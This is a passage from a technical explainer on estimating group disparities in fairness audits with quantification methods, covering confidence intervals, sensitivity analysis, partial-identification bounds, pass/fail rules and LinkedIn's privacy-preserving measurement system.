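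COMPAS is also the smallest dataset, with fewer than 1,800 people in each part, so its results in the first test could reflect sample size rather than group predictability. The second test helps separate these explanations because the auxiliary sample had 1,000 people for every dataset. ACC's error was still about three times as high on COMPAS and CreditCard as on Adult, and EM's was about twice as high. Results on CreditCard were also poor in the first test, even with 10,000 labelled people. Group predictability therefore looks like the main reason for the poor results on both datasets.

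A rough calculation shows how strong the effect can be. It assumes a labelled cell with 250 people from each group and a deployment cell with a true prevalence of 50%. If the group classifier has a true positive rate of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.20, uncertainty about these two rates gives the ACC estimate a standard error of about 3 points. If the rates are 0.55 and 0.45, the standard error is about 22 points. EM uses the scores more efficiently, but its accuracy is still limited by how much information the features contain about group membership.

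Before starting, an auditor can check the gap between the two rates among the labelled people. If it is only 0.1, better features or more labels will probably help more than a different quantifier.

### Search rankings with several groups

Jaenich and colleagues also tested their per-search correction on attributes with more than two values. They used Wikipedia articles from the 2022 Fair Ranking Track of TREC, a long-running series of search competitions. The articles are labelled with the location they cover, the gender of their subject and the age of their topic. Simple classifiers predicted these attributes with more than 75% accuracy.

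1. Divide the articles at random into a labelled half and an unlabelled half.
2. Train a group classifier on 500 labelled articles per group.
3. Draw a correction pool from the remaining labelled articles. In the main tests it held 10,000.
4. Run one of the 97 searches on both the pool and the unlabelled half, and take the top 1,000 results from each.
5. Keep at most the 200 most relevant labelled articles per group, and use them to estimate the correction.
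6. Estimate the group shares among the top 50, 100, 500 and 1,000 unlabelled results, and compute a fairness score from them.

The score measures how far the groups' shares near the top of the ranking depart from their shares among all relevant articles. If $\mathbf{p}_k$ contains the shares among the top $k$ results and $\mathbf{p}^*$ the shares among all relevant articles, the score is

$$\text{rKL} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{k} \frac{1}{\log_2 k}\, D_{KL}(\mathbf{p}_k \,\|\, \mathbf{p}^*), \qquad Z=\sum_k \frac{1}{\log_2 k}.$$

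Here $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of shares are equal. The logarithm gives the top of the ranking more weight, because users pay more attention to it. With these four values of $k$, the top 50 results get a weight of 33% and the top 1,000 get 19%.

The table gives the average absolute error in the score with several groups. The baseline takes the group shares directly from the labelled search results.

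| Attribute | Labelled shares | CC | PACC | KDEy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 0.188 | 0.212 | 0.298 | 0.132 |
| Gender | 0.305 | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.037 |
| Age of topic | 0.213 | 0.173 | 0.285 | 0.129 |

KDEy had the lowest error for every attribute, and its advantage over CC was statistically significant. PACC was worse than CC for two of the three attributes. KDEy was also best in the two-group tests, with errors between 0.011 and 0.017, but its advantage over CC was not statistically significant. The classifiers may have been so accurate with two groups that a correction could improve little.

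PACC consistently beat CC on a different measure, for which Jaenich and colleagues averaged each group's error as a fraction of its true share. This measure gives small groups more influence, since overstating a 2% share by two points counts as a 100% error, while overstating a 40% share by the same amount counts as 5%. An auditor who cares most about a small minority might therefore prefer PACC, but one who needs an accurate overall score might not.

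The labelled results matched the unlabelled ones only approximately. The top 1,000 results from a pool of 10,000 are a tenth of the pool, whereas the top 1,000 from the 3.25 million unlabelled articles are about one in 3,000. The labelled results were therefore less relevant to the search on average. Enlarging the pool made the match closer but did not markedly improve the group shares estimated by PACC or KDEy, so an auditor using either method with only a modest pool should lose little accuracy.

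As in the study by Fabris and colleagues, the labelled and unlabelled data came from a single collection, and the researchers created much of the shift themselves, here by capping each group at 200 articles. They acknowledge that people who volunteer their data to a real platform may differ from those who do not. Their results support correcting each selected set separately and using KDEy to do so. The results do not show whether plain ACC or EM is better, because the researchers tested neither.

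### Use in real audits

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published audit of a deployed system that used ACC or EM to estimate demographic disparity, and no later study that compares the two on that task. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) describes several companies that infer demographic groups. Airbnb has people judge users' perceived race from names and photographs, and LinkedIn infers age from graduation dates and gender from first names. Meta uses BISG to estimate the racial make-up of audiences for housing, job and credit advertisements, under a settlement with the US Department of Justice. Imana and colleagues could not tell whether Meta's system accounts for BISG's errors.

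One proposed correction for outside audits of advertising is related to ACC. The auditor shows two advertisements to the same audience at the same time and compares the share of Black people among the recipients of each. The platform reports only totals, so the auditor has to choose an audience in which half the people are labelled Black and half are labelled white. In a sample of 100,000 North Carolina voters, 47% of those BISG labelled Black with a cut-off of one half were white, and 3% belonged to other groups.

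Such errors make any skew look smaller than it is. Suppose the platform shows an advertisement to 8.7% of the Black people in the audience and 11.3% of everyone else. With the error rates from North Carolina, the auditor would see it reach about 10.0% of those labelled Black and 10.9% of those labelled white, so the measured gap would be 0.9 points instead of 2.6. Each observed rate is a mixture of the two true rates in known proportions, so the auditor can solve for the true rates.

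In simulations, this correction detected skews that the uncorrected figures missed, especially with small audiences or slight skews. But the simulated platform matched the correction's assumptions exactly. The correction also magnifies the noise in the original counts, while the significance test treats the corrected counts as if the platform had reported them, so the test's false alarm rate may exceed the nominal 5%.

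The closest field use of an EM-type method is McCartan and colleagues' work on US tax records. Their model, BIRDiE, starts from BISG probabilities and uses EM to estimate how the outcome varies by race, whereas SLD uses EM to adjust a classifier to new group shares. BIRDiE assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race in the same place. This removes the need for an auxiliary sample, though the model still depends on census tables of names and places.

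In North Carolina's voter file, which records race, the true gap between Black and white voters in Democratic registration was 54.6 points. PCC with BISG probabilities estimated 24.1 points, and BIRDiE estimated 48.5. McCartan and colleagues then applied BIRDiE to tax data and found that Black and Hispanic filers claimed the mortgage interest deduction much less often than white and Asian filers. Nobody can check that result in the same way because the tax data lack true race labels.

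*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) examines audits that enter predicted race into a regression as if it were true race. Prediction errors shrink the estimated disparities even when the predictions are accurate overall, and the paper calls for audit methods that correct for these errors. *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* (2026) uses the Adult data, with race as the hidden attribute and actual income as the outcome. For the contrast between races that the proxy could distinguish best, the estimate was 0.034 (standard error 0.017), against a true value of 0.028.

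## How uncertain the estimates are

An estimated disparity can be wrong because the samples are small or because an assumption is false. More data reduces sampling error but not the error from a false assumption, so an auditor should estimate the two errors separately.

### The sampling error of ACC

ACC combines three estimates. The share $c$ that the group classifier labels 1 comes from the deployment data, the true positive rate from labelled members of group 1, and the false positive rate from labelled members of group 0. As shown earlier, ACC multiplies small errors in these estimates by $1/(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})$, $-\pi/(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})$ and $-(1-\pi)/(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})$, in that order. The three estimates come from different people, so their errors are independent and the variances add:

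$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\pi) \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}(c) + \pi^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\text{TPR}) + (1-\pi)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\text{FPR})}{(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})^2}.$$

The formula is approximate because it treats ACC as a straight line over the range of likely errors. This works poorly when the gap between the two rates is small compared with the errors in them.

Each of the three estimates is a share, and the variance of a share $s$ among $n$ people is $s(1-s)/n$. Suppose that the auditor has group labels for 500 approved and 500 denied people, of whom 100 and 200 belong to group 1. For the approved applicants in the loan example,

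$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\pi_A) \approx \frac{\frac{0.16\times 0.84}{4000} + 0.20^2\,\frac{0.60\times 0.40}{100} + 0.80^2\,\frac{0.05\times 0.95}{400}}{0.55^2} = 0.00068.$$

The standard error is the square root of the variance, or 2.6 percentage points. The table shows where the variance comes from in each cell, in squared percentage points.

| Source of error | Approved | Denied |
|---|---|---|
| Share labelled 1 in the deployment data | 1.1 | 1.2 |
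| True positive rate | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| False positive rate | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| Total | 6.8 | 10.2 |
| Standard error, in points | 2.6 | 3.2 |

An error of one point in the prevalence among the approved changes the estimated disparity by about 1.25 points. Among the denied, the same error changes it by about 0.88 points in the opposite direction. Nobody is in both cells, so the variances add again:

$$\text{SE}(\hat\delta) \approx \sqrt{(1.25\times 2.6)^2 + (0.88\times 3.2)^2} = 4.3 \text{ points}.$$

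The 95% confidence interval around the estimate of −22.1 points runs from −30.5 to −13.6. It excludes zero, so the auditor can be confident that group 1 has a lower approval rate, provided the error rates carry over from the sample. A true disparity of 5 points would be about one standard error from zero, and an audit of this size would detect it about one time in five. The disparity would have to be about 12 or 13 points for the audit to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

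### What the correction costs

If the labelled people in each cell are a random sample of that cell, the auditor can skip the group classifier and estimate the two prevalences directly from their labels. Each estimate has variance $\pi(1-\pi)/500$, which gives standard errors of 1.8 and 2.2 points. Propagating these errors through Bayes' rule gives a standard error of 3.0 points for the disparity, compared with 4.3 for ACC.

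ACC has about twice the variance because it uses the labelled people only to measure the classifier and ignores their group shares, which are useful information when they are right. In this example, ACC has the lower mean squared error only when the direct reading has a bias of more than about 3 points. In the bank's survey, the direct reading was off by 7.5 points because members of group 1 were more willing to answer, so ACC was the better choice.

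### More data and smaller groups

Deployment data are usually plentiful, but adding more would barely reduce the uncertainty in this example. With unlimited applicants, the first row of the table above would drop to zero, but the standard error of the disparity would fall only from 4.3 to 4.0 points. Labelling four times as many people instead, 2,000 in each cell, would reduce it to 2.6 points.

An auditor who treated the error rates as exact would make the opposite mistake and understate the uncertainty. They would count only the first row and get a standard error of 1.6 points.

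The disparity is also harder to estimate when a group is small. Suppose group 1 makes up 3% of the approved and 6% of the denied, and the classifier has the same error rates as before. Group 1's approval rate is still 25%, and the disparity is −15.8 points. With 500 labelled people per cell in these proportions, the standard errors of the two prevalences are 2.0 and 3.3 points, almost the same as before. But the standard error of the disparity is about 17 points, which is larger than the disparity.

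This is because the division in Bayes' rule magnifies errors for a group that is now only 4.8% of all applicants. Most of the error in the prevalences comes from the false positive rate. The true positive rate is estimated from only 15 labelled people among the approved, but it adds little error because the formula multiplies its variance by $\pi^2$.

### Bootstrap intervals

The bootstrap finds an interval by repeating the estimate on resampled data. It works for ACC, PACC and EM alike, and the auditor needs no variance formula. Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch (2025), in *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy*, resampled the labelled and the unlabelled data together. For an audit, the steps are:

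1. In each decision cell, draw labelled people with replacement, keeping the original number from each group.
2. Draw people with replacement from the matching cell of the deployment data.
3. Estimate both prevalences from these draws and apply Bayes' rule to get a disparity.
4. Repeat 1,000 times or more. The middle 95% of the results is the interval.

The third step includes Bayes' rule, so the interval allows for the division that makes small groups difficult.

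Resampling only the deployment data would ignore the uncertainty in the error rates. Tasche (2019), in *Confidence intervals for class prevalences under prior probability shift*, measured the effect of this omission in simulations. The labelled sample had 33 positive and 67 negative cases, the unlabelled sample had 500 cases, and the true prevalence was 20%. Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the true prevalence, and it should be about 90% for the 90% intervals in the table. Widths are in percentage points.

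| Method | Coverage, labelled sample treated as exact | Width | Coverage, both samples resampled | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACC, cut-off of one half | 69% | 8.1 | 95% | 15.1 |
| ACC, cut-off with the widest gap | 64% | 8.5 | 93% | 17.0 |
| Median sweep | 66% | 8.2 | 91% | 12.9 |
| Maximum likelihood, as in EM | 75% | 7.2 | 92% | 12.1 |

Each coverage figure comes from 100 simulations, so the differences within a column could be due to chance, but the difference between the two columns is far too large for that. Plain ACC had the widest intervals in most of the study, while maximum likelihood and PACC had some of the narrowest.

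A better classifier also narrows the interval. One measure of this is AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a random member of group 1 higher than a random member of group 0. When Tasche reduced the AUC from 96% to 76%, with known error rates and 500 unlabelled cases, ACC's average interval widened from 8.5 to 19.1 points. In the loan example, the group classifier's labels alone have an AUC of about 78% among the approved and 80% among the denied.

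With weak classifiers and small samples, the intervals are so wide that they are almost useless. With 100 labelled cases, 50 unlabelled cases and an AUC of 76%, their average width was 47 percentage points for maximum likelihood and 67 for ACC. When the true prevalence was 5%, the average estimates were about 8% for maximum likelihood and 13% for ACC. Tasche suggests that this bias comes from replacing negative estimates with zero, since that raises the lowest estimates but leaves equally large overestimates unchanged.

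Some resampling methods fail when group shares change. Tasche tested error-adjusted bootstrapping, a method by Daughton and Paul. Its coverage was sufficient when prevalence fell from 33% to 20%, but when prevalence fell from 67% to 20%, coverage was only 14% or 22%, depending on the cut-off.

The variance formula covers the wider population the applicants came from, but an auditor may want the disparity among these 10,000 applicants only. The standard error for that disparity is slightly smaller, at 4.2 points instead of 4.3. Statisticians call an interval for the actual share in a sample a prediction interval. Tasche found that, for most methods, ordinary confidence intervals contained this share often enough even with 50 unlabelled cases, so the auditor has little reason to calculate a separate prediction interval.

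### Bayesian intervals

A Bayesian method starts with a probability distribution over all the unknown values and updates it with the data. Ziegler and Czyż (2023), in *Bayesian Quantification with Black-Box Estimators*, built such a model for ACC. For the approved applicants it has three unknowns, the two error rates and the prevalence. If 60 of the 100 labelled members of group 1 and 20 of the 400 labelled members of group 0 receive label 1, as do 640 of the 4,000 applicants, then the likelihood is proportional to

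$$t^{60}(1-t)^{40}\; f^{20}(1-f)^{380}\; c^{640}(1-c)^{3360}, \qquad c = \pi t + (1-\pi) f,$$

where $t$ is the true positive rate and $f$ is the false positive rate. The auditor multiplies this by a prior distribution, for instance one that treats all values between 0 and 1 as equally likely. A sampling program then draws many plausible combinations of $t$, $f$ and $\pi$. After doing the same for the denied, the auditor pairs the draws from the two cells and applies Bayes' rule to each pair. The middle 95% of the resulting disparities is the interval.

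The prior excludes negative values, so the prevalence can never be negative in this model. The model also never divides by the gap between the error rates. If the classifier cannot distinguish the groups, ACC fails, but the Bayesian distribution of the prevalence stays as wide as the prior, which correctly indicates that the data contain no information about the prevalence. Ziegler and Czyż tested only the model's single best estimates, which were about as accurate as those of existing corrections when there were as many predicted labels as classes.

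Igiraneza and colleagues extended the idea to scores. Their method, Precise Quantifier, sorts the classifier's scores into eight bins and estimates how often each group falls into each bin. Using 16 or 32 bins sometimes reduced its coverage. Precise Quantifier had narrower intervals than every competitor, with sufficient coverage, when the AUC was at least 86%. The same was true in simulations with an AUC of 86% when the labelled sample was more than half the size of the unlabelled one. The bank has a weaker group classifier and about ten times as many applicants as labelled people, so it could not count on getting narrower intervals from this method. Bootstrapped EM had the second-narrowest intervals overall.

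The largest comparison is *Geometry-Aware Bayesian Quantification via Compositional Data Analysis*, by Moreo, González and del Coz (2026). They used 42 datasets with 2 to 100 classes, and on most of them drew 500 test samples with different class shares. The table gives the average distance between actual coverage and the intended 95%, and the size of the region the intervals cover as a percentage of all possible combinations of class shares.

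| Method | Distance from 95% coverage, in points | Size of region |
|---|---|---|
| CC with bootstrap | 39 | 1.7% |
| PCC with bootstrap | 52 | 1.2% |
| Bayesian ACC | 4 | 5.4% |
| Bayesian EM | 11 | 3.0% |
| Bayesian KDEy, two versions | 7 and 8 | 3.6% |

CC and PCC had the smallest regions and by far the worst coverage. Resampling measures how much an estimate varies, but does not detect a bias present in every resample. An auditor who bootstrapped CC in the loan example would get a narrow interval around −34.5 points, well away from the true −22.1.

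Bayesian ACC came closest to 95%, but it also had the largest regions. Moreo and colleagues also tried adjusting the width of each method's intervals using held-out labelled data. This moved KDEy and EM closer to 95%, to distances of 3 and 6 points, but moved ACC further away, to 7 points.

All the corrected methods in these studies assume prior probability shift or its weak form, and the tests used shifts that satisfy it. The coverage figures therefore apply only when the assumption holds. If it fails, a 95% interval may contain the true value far less often.

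### When the error rates may be wrong

A sensitivity analysis shows how much a false assumption could matter. The auditor changes an error rate by a plausible amount, leaves the observed data as they are, and recalculates the disparity. In the loan example, the classifier labels 49% of the denied as group 1. Suppose that its true positive rate among them could be anywhere from 0.80 to 0.90, instead of exactly 0.85:

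| True positive rate among the denied | Prevalence among the denied | Disparity, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 43.6% | −25.2 |
| 0.85 | 40.0% | −22.1 |
| 0.90 | 36.9% | −19.3 |

This sensitivity range of six points is much narrower than the 95% confidence interval, which is 17 points wide. But labelling more people like those in the original survey would narrow only the confidence interval. To allow for both kinds of error, the auditor can calculate a confidence interval at each end of the sensitivity range and report the span from the lowest value to the highest, which here is −33.7 to −10.8 points.

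The false positive rate matters more. With the true positive rate back at 0.85, raising the false positive rate among the denied from 0.20 to 0.30 moves the disparity from −26.0 to −17.0 points.

The auditor can also ask how wrong the rates would have to be to change the conclusion. Changing only the true positive rate among the denied could not produce parity, since even a rate of 100% would leave a disparity of −14.5 points. If all four error rates could each be wrong by up to five points, the disparity could be anywhere from −40.4 to −2.9 points. It would reach zero only if all four were wrong by about six points, each in the direction that shrinks the disparity.

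The result is reliable only if the range of rates the auditor considers includes the true rates. In the earlier example of an undetected failure, the true positive rate among the denied fell from 0.85 to 0.70, and the ACC estimate was −12.5 points. Trying values from 0.80 to 0.90 would have given estimates from −15.3 to −9.9, a range that misses the true disparity of −22.1. The auditor therefore needs evidence for the range of rates, such as fresh labels or the differences in the classifier's accuracy between regions or years.

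### Bounds from two separate datasets

Auditors who have decisions in one dataset and group labels in another cannot measure the error rates in each decision cell. They can still calculate which disparities the data allow. Kallus and colleagues do this for each combination of proxy features. If a share $p$ of people with certain features belong to group 1 and a share $q$ are approved, then the share who are both in group 1 and approved must satisfy

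$$\max(0,\; p+q-1) \;\le\; P(S=1,\hat{Y}=1\mid Z) \;\le\; \min(p,\,q).$$

The upper limit holds because the overlap of two sets cannot be larger than the smaller set. The lower limit is above zero only if the two sets are too large to fit without overlapping.

In the North and South example, the calculation is simple:

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Members of group 1 | 800 | 2,400 |
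| Approved applicants | 2,600 | 1,400 |
| Fewest possible approved members of group 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Most possible approved members of group 1 | 800 | 1,400 |

The bank could have approved between 0 and 2,200 of the 3,200 members of group 1. The disparity could therefore be anywhere from −58.8 to +42.3 points. Knowing the neighbourhoods lowers the upper limit from +88.2 to +42.3 points, but the auditor still cannot tell which group has the higher approval rate, however many applicants there are.

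These bounds are sharp, meaning that every value between them is compatible with the data. To allow for sampling error, Kallus and colleagues estimate the standard error of each bound and move the bound outwards by 1.96 standard errors. With large samples, the widened interval contains the whole range of possible disparities at least 95% of the time.

In a test of the method on 14,903 US mortgage applications, with county, income or both as proxies, the bounds always contained the true disparity, but they were wide, and every confidence interval included zero. Sampling error was small compared with the width of the bounds, so a larger sample would not have helped much. The bounds were narrower when income was the only proxy and the joint distribution of race and approval was assumed to change smoothly with income. These narrower bounds suggested that the approval rate for white applicants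 was higher than the rate for Black applicants or about the same.

Better proxies can make the bounds informative. In a second study, Kallus and colleagues examined a formula for prescribing the blood thinner warfarin, using data on 4,891 patients. They compared how often it recommended a high dose to patients of different races who needed one. Two genes that predict the right dose are also closely related to race. With these genes as proxies, the bounds showed clearly that the formula was less likely to recommend a high dose to Asian patients who needed one than to other patients who needed one.

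For their bounds, Kallus and colleagues still assume that the two datasets come from the same population, though they note that only the group probabilities given the proxies need to be the same in both. Fabris and colleagues do not require a common population because they expect populations to change between the survey and the audit.

Ramineni and colleagues find the range of possible disparities by listing joint distributions. Three yes-or-no variables, such as savings, occupation and ethnicity, have a joint distribution with eight unknown probabilities. Given a bank's table of savings and occupation and a public table of occupation and ethnicity, two of these probabilities determine the rest. Trying 100 values of each of the two gives up to 10,000 joint distributions. The bounds are the lowest and highest disparities among the distributions that fit both tables.

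In the 25,000 simulated audits, the bounds were 57 points wide on average. The width hardly changed when the two tables differed in how common each occupation was. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of variables, so the method would need a more efficient search before an auditor could use it on a model with dozens of features.

Even wide bounds can show whether a ratio is above or below a threshold, as long as they lie entirely on one side of it. On the Adult dataset, every joint distribution that Ramineni and colleagues found gave a ratio of the two groups' rates below 0.8, the threshold US employment regulators use to flag possible discrimination.

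### From an interval to a verdict

Few real systems have a disparity of exactly zero, so an audit usually has to decide whether a disparity is acceptable. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, propose that the auditor choose in advance the largest acceptable disparity, called the tolerance. The auditor certifies a violation only if the lower confidence bound on the size of the disparity exceeds the tolerance. With large samples, an auditor using a 95% bound wrongly certifies a violation at most 5% of the time.

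Failing to certify a violation does not prove that the model is acceptable, since a very small sample would hardly ever certify anything. To declare a pass, the auditor also needs an upper bound. If the tolerance is 10 points in either direction, the rule is:

- **Fail** if the whole interval lies below −10 or above +10.
- **Pass** if the whole interval lies between −10 and +10.
- **Undecided** otherwise.

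The verdict depends on which errors the interval includes. The table applies the rule to the loan example.

| Errors included | Possible disparities, in points | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | −30.5 to −13.6 | Fail |
| Sampling error, and up to five points of error in the true positive rate among the denied | −33.7 to −10.8 | Fail |
| Up to five points of error in all four rates, without sampling error | −40.4 to −2.9 | Undecided |
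| Bounds from neighbourhood alone, without sampling error | −58.8 to +42.3 | Undecided |

Even a model with no disparity is unlikely to pass unless the auditor has a large labelled sample. Suppose the bank's model satisfied parity exactly, with group 1 making up 32% of both cells. With 500 labelled people per cell in the same proportions, the standard error of the disparity would be 4.8 points, and the interval would extend about 9.5 points on each side of the estimate. The model would pass only if the estimate fell within about half a point of zero, and the probability of that is roughly 9%. For an 80% chance of passing, the auditor would need about 1,600 labelled people in each cell.

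Tang and colleagues propose separate tests for certifying a violation and for screening for possible problems. A regulator considering a penalty wants few false accusations, but a company looking for early warnings may accept more false alarms to miss fewer real disparities. The screening tests therefore raise more alarms near the tolerance. For an auditor who checks many separate groups at once, Tang and colleagues combine the certification test with a standard procedure that limits the expected share of false accusations among the flagged groups.

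Their tests assume that the auditor knows everyone's group. The same decision rule applies to estimated prevalences, but the interval must include the uncertainty in the group classifier's error rates. Treating those rates as exact gives a standard error of 1.6 points. With that standard error, the model with perfect parity would seem much easier to pass than it is, and the auditor would fail acceptable models too often.

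## Privacy and legal limits on group estimates

An audit produces two group rates, which do not identify any individual. Fabris and colleagues count this as a further advantage of quantifiers. A company that predicts each customer's race to check its fairness could later use the predictions for other purposes without the customers' consent. Fabris and colleagues argue that quantification separates the desirable goal of measuring groups from the undesirable side effect of inferring a person's group.

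### Good totals from poor guesses

A total can be right even when the guesses about individuals are poor. In the North and South example, the group classifier never gives anyone more than a 48% probability of belonging to group 1, yet PACC recovers the prevalence in both decision cells exactly. Someone who used the same classifier to list the most likely members of group 1 would get a list of southerners, 52% of whom belong to group 0.

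Fabris and colleagues tested the claim by measuring how well each method estimated prevalence and how well it predicted each person's group. PACC improved the prevalence estimates, but its individual predictions were as poor as the underlying classifier's, because its formula corrects the average without changing each person's probability. EM improved both somewhat because it also updates the individual probabilities, but its individual predictions became unreliable under large shifts.

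EM therefore separates the two goals less cleanly than PACC. In the earlier two-score example, the classifier gives everyone with a high score an 80% probability of belonging to group 1, but the correct figure in the deployment data is 50%. A snooper with only the original probabilities would be overconfident, whereas one with EM's updated probabilities would know how far to trust each guess.

### Why poor accuracy is not protection

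All of these methods require the auditor to build a group classifier, and anyone with the classifier and an applicant's record can use it to predict that applicant's group. The classifier labels 640 of the bank's approved applicants as group 1, and 480 of them belong to it. An employee who wanted to target group 1 could use that list, and would also target the 160 people wrongly included.

Average accuracy is also a poor measure of accuracy for the people who are easiest to classify. A classifier based on surnames and addresses may do little better than guessing for most applicants, but identify the group of a few with distinctive names almost with certainty.

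Privacy also conflicts with precision. A group classifier that barely distinguishes the groups reveals little about individuals, but, as shown earlier, it makes the estimates too noisy to be useful. An auditor who wants a narrower interval therefore has a reason to build a classifier that infers individuals' groups more accurately.

Differential privacy, the best-known formal privacy guarantee, limits what anyone can learn about a person, whatever else they know. It requires an algorithm to add enough randomness that changing one person's record barely changes the probability of any output. ACC, PACC and EM add no randomness, so even their totals can leak information about individuals. In the North and South example, the probabilities of the 4,000 approved applicants add up to 1,088.00. If one person withdraws and the bank repeats the calculation, the total becomes 1,087.52. Anyone who sees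 both totals and knows who withdrew can subtract one from the other and learn that the bank's classifier gave that person a probability of 0.48.

An auditor can reduce these risks by deleting the individual predictions after counting them, because ACC needs only the number of people labelled 1 in each cell and EM needs only the number of people at each score. Fabris and colleagues also mention proposals for people to disclose their group to a trusted third party or share it in encrypted form.

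### Objections to assigning groups

Some objections would remain even if nobody misused the classifier. A proxy method learns which traits go with which group, so it may encode and reinforce stereotypes. A classifier that predicts sex from occupation, for example, uses being a nurse as evidence of being a woman. Fabris and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add that assigning people to a group from outside can be harmful in itself. They prefer self-reported labels.

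They also accept that rigid categories erase people who do not fit them. Quantifiers have this problem even when their estimates are otherwise accurate. The estimated prevalences must add up to one, so if the survey offers only two categories, the method divides everyone else between them. An auditor could not then see that a third group had a much lower approval rate.

Osoba and colleagues at LinkedIn make the opposing argument in the paper on their company's audit system: without any measurement, discrimination goes unnoticed. They also describe how much the categories depend on the country. The United States has official categories that its census uses and most people recognise, although the 1997 version had no clear place for people of Middle Eastern descent. A 2024 revision adds a category for them, which federal agencies must adopt by March 2029. In Europe, the relevant distinctions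 may be migration status, religion, or Roma or African descent, depending on the country. Better statistics will not make an audit meaningful if officials and the people affected cannot agree on what a group is.

### Safeguards in LinkedIn's system

LinkedIn's system shows how far a company can go in protecting individual records. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system measures whether the site's ranking models treat US racial and ethnic groups equally. About 6% of US members have reported their race or ethnicity in a voluntary survey. The researchers considered this sample too sparse and too self-selected to use alone. When they tried to correct for the self-selection statistically, their estimates of bias had the right direction but an unreliable size.

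The system instead combines the survey answers with BISG probabilities for six groups. One team, the tester, holds this group data, while the product team holds the model's scores and outcomes. The two teams compute group averages together.

1. The tester randomly changes some of the survey answers.
2. It adds the BISG probabilities, and slightly lowers any probability above 0.825 by a random amount. This makes survey answers harder to tell apart from BISG estimates.
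3. It encrypts the member IDs and the probabilities with separate keys, sends them to the product team and deletes its readable copy.
4. The product team encrypts those IDs a second time, shuffles the records and returns them. It also sends its own records, with IDs and outcomes encrypted.
5. The tester adds its own encryption to the product team's IDs. The order of the two encryptions does not matter, so each member now has the same scrambled ID in both tables. The tester matches the records and deletes the IDs.
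6. The tester decrypts the group probabilities, which no longer have IDs attached, and uses them to weight the outcomes, which stay encrypted. The encryption allows it to add the outcomes and multiply them by known numbers without reading them.
7. The product team decrypts only the totals and divides them to get each group's average.

Before the last step, the tester multiplies the two totals for each group by the same secret random number. If the totals were 800 and 3,200 and the secret number were 7, the product team would see 5,600 and 22,400. It would still get the correct rate of 25%, but would not learn either original total.

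The first step, randomised response, provides a formal guarantee for people who answered the survey. With $k$ groups and a privacy parameter $\epsilon$, the tester keeps a true answer with probability

$$\frac{e^{\epsilon}}{e^{\epsilon}+k-1},$$

and otherwise replaces it with one of the other groups at random. LinkedIn uses six groups and $\epsilon = 4.5$, so it keeps 94.7% of answers and changes 5.3%. Any recorded answer is then at most $e^{4.5}$, or about 90, times as likely under one true group as under another.

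That is weak protection by itself. If 10% of respondents belong to a group, someone recorded as a member has a 91% chance of actually belonging to it. Osoba and colleagues acknowledge that the parameter is at the high end for a standalone guarantee. They rely on it mainly to protect respondents when the company runs many measurements, and on encryption and deletion for everything else. Internal rules also require legal approval and a minimum number of people, partly to prevent the kind of subtraction shown above.

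Randomised response reduces an audit's accuracy only slightly, because its error rates are known exactly. For any one group, it has a true positive rate of 0.947 and a false positive rate of 0.011. ACC can use these rates to recover the group's share among respondents, and the rates stay the same under any prior probability shift.

Average accuracy is a poor measure of privacy because some members' groups are much easier to predict than others'. LinkedIn set its clipping threshold at 0.825 so that 90% of members' largest BISG probabilities fall below it. For the other 10%, BISG uses only a surname and a postcode to assign one group a probability of more than 82.5%.

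Other companies use different protections. According to Osoba and colleagues, Airbnb uses an outside partner and groups similar records so that no individual stands out, and Meta adds randomness to the final totals. LinkedIn adds randomness to the survey answers before any calculation.

### What LinkedIn's estimator assumes

LinkedIn's system uses the weighted estimator, which amounts to PCC, rather than ACC or EM. The encryption protects the records but does not affect the estimator's bias.

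The estimator is therefore reliable only if the probabilities are calibrated for LinkedIn's members and the outcome is uncorrelated with group among members who share a surname and area. The second condition is doubtful, because a ranking model can use a member's whole career history. If members of a disadvantaged group do worse than others with the same surname and area, the system will understate the disparity. Osoba and colleagues recognise that members with uninformative names and addresses count almost equally towards every group, which also pulls the measured disparities towards zero.

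The system could compute a PACC correction, which needs only averages of a kind it can already calculate. It is harder to establish whether the 6% who answered the survey resemble other members of the same group who received the same decision. If they do not, PACC could make the estimates worse.

### Validation and limits at LinkedIn

Osoba and colleagues checked the encrypted calculation on 40,000 artificial searches with known answers. All the results they list were within 0.0003 of the known answers, so encryption did not distort the arithmetic. The researchers made the group probabilities independent of the outcomes, so the check does not test whether the system correctly estimates disparities between real groups.

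LinkedIn also compared versions of BISG with the survey answers. Adding first names brought no meaningful improvement. Dropping the address slightly improved the overall fit but made the predictions worse for smaller groups, so LinkedIn kept the standard version. The comparison covers only members who chose to answer.

Survey respondents also seem to hold senior jobs more often than members overall. The system estimated that 23.3% of white members and 21.9% of Black members held senior jobs, while an earlier analysis of respondents alone found 34.6% and 33.4%. Both analyses found a slightly higher rate among white members, but the respondents' rates were about one and a half times as high, so an auditor who applied them to all members would have greatly overstated how many in each group were senior.

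In production, the system found no statistically significant disparity in either of the two ranking models that the paper covers. For the model that ranks members, the researchers merged Black, Hispanic and Native American members into a single group to get enough data, which could hide a disadvantage for any one of the three. For the model that recommends items to members, the quality of recommendations did not differ significantly between the six groups, but every group's score was below 80% of the score for the full test data, probably because the audited members were unrepresentative. The system excludes everyone outside the United States, because BISG does not apply to them, and residents of some states with stricter privacy laws.

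These results are also weaker than they look because LinkedIn reports a disparity only when the groups' confidence intervals do not overlap. For two independent estimates with the same standard error, 95% intervals separate only when the difference exceeds 3.9 times that standard error, while an ordinary 5% test requires 2.8 times. As Osoba and colleagues note, the intervals also account only for sampling error, not for errors in the BISG probabilities.

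Testing the safeguarded exchange between the two teams also cost at least ten times as much as testing a comparable system run by one team.

### Where the law applies

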